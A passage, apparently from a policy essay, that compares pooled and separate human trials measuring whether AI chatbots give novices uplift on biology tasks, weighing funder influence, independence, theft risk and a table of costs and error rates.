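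Even a perfectly run trial covers only a few of the ways someone might cause harm. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways the study left out. Six companies running six different trials might cover more pathways, even if they didn't plan to. An official-looking pooled trial could discourage that variety, because a company that had paid for it could point to it when asked for other tests.

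Funders may also influence what the trial tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* discloses that funders were consulted on aspects of the study's design but had no authority over it. Rivalry between companies gives some protection, since Google would presumably object to a task chosen to make Claude look good. But the companies would have no such reason to object to choices that make all chatbots look harmless, such as an unrealistically hard task or a short training session, because they would all benefit. Nothing suggests that Active Site's funders pushed for such choices, and the trial turned out harder than its organisers expected. A funder with the opposite interest, such as a biosecurity charity, helps to balance the companies, but having independent scientists finalise the tasks before the funders see them would be better still.

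Truly independent people are hard to find. "The AI uplift world, it's still kind of small," one expert told Paskov and colleagues. The first-named author of the Active Site paper is also an author of Paskov's study, and Paskov helped design the trial. One of the three people on the committee that decided who had attended enough sessions is also listed among the SecureBio staff who helped with the trial. SecureBio then co-ran the online trial with the larger effect and later reanalysed Active Site's transcripts. These overlaps are disclosed and probably improved the work, but because of them a second trial by another organisation could share many of the first one's assumptions.

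The danger of theft depends on what the organisers store. A pooled planning trial might keep in one place a rubric for attack plans, hundreds of graded plans and three companies' models without safeguards, so a single break-in would expose all of them. Separate trials give thieves more targets, but each one holds less. Pooling therefore suits harmless laboratory tasks much better than attack planning. Even in a laboratory trial, the organisers never need copies of the models, because each developer can run its own model, let participants connect to it and cut off access on the last day.

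### Three arrangements compared

Whether developers should pool their testing or test separately depends a good deal on whether they share their findings. Suppose three developers have models that all give beginners serious uplift, and any one trial has a 30% chance of missing it. All the trials are the size of Active Site's and cost the same, and their errors are independent. In the last arrangement, an outside team repeats the pooled trial, and all three developers see both results and respond if either is alarming.

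| Arrangement | Volunteers | Cost | Chance that nobody finds the danger | Average number of developers wrongly reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate trials, results kept secret | 459 | $5.7 million | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| One pooled trial | 153 | $1.9 million | 30% | 0.9 |
| A pooled trial and an independent repeat | 306 | $3.8 million | 9% | 0.27 |

Separate trials are very likely to reveal the danger to at least one developer. But if that developer keeps its result secret, the other two each have a 30% chance of being wrongly reassured. A single pooled trial wrongly reassures either all three developers or none. On average, it wrongly reassures as many developers as secret separate trials do, at a third of the cost.

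Adding one independent repeat cuts the average number of developers wrongly reassured by more than two-thirds and still uses a third fewer volunteers than separate trials. If the three developers ran separate trials and shared every alarm immediately, the average would be 0.08, lower than for any arrangement in the table, but they would need 459 volunteers.

Acting when either of two trials shows uplift also produces more false alarms. If the models are safe and each trial has a 10% chance of wrongly showing uplift, one pooled trial produces a false alarm 10% of the time, while two separate trials produce at least one 19% of the time. The extra false alarms would be reasonable to accept if the response is to keep safeguards on for a few more months while someone investigates. They would be less reasonable to accept if all three companies had to withdraw a product that scientists were using.

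The repeat has this advantage only if the second team doesn't copy the first, so the repeat should use another laboratory, different funders and at least one task that follows a different pathway. Paskov and colleagues similarly recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, because no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe.

Not every round has to be repeated. Two pooled trials and one repeat a year would cost $5.7 million at Active Site's price, or $1.9 million for each of three developers. A repeat is most useful after a reassuring result that somebody wants to rely on, for example to relax a safeguard. After an alarming result, developers can act first and spend the repeat's budget on finding out which model was responsible.

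Some cases would still need separate trials. A company that wants to know whether its own filters stop beginners has to test those filters, and a company about to publish a model's weights may not be able to wait for the next round. Developers could use the shared tasks in these trials and publish the results in the same format, so that the next pooled analysis can include them.
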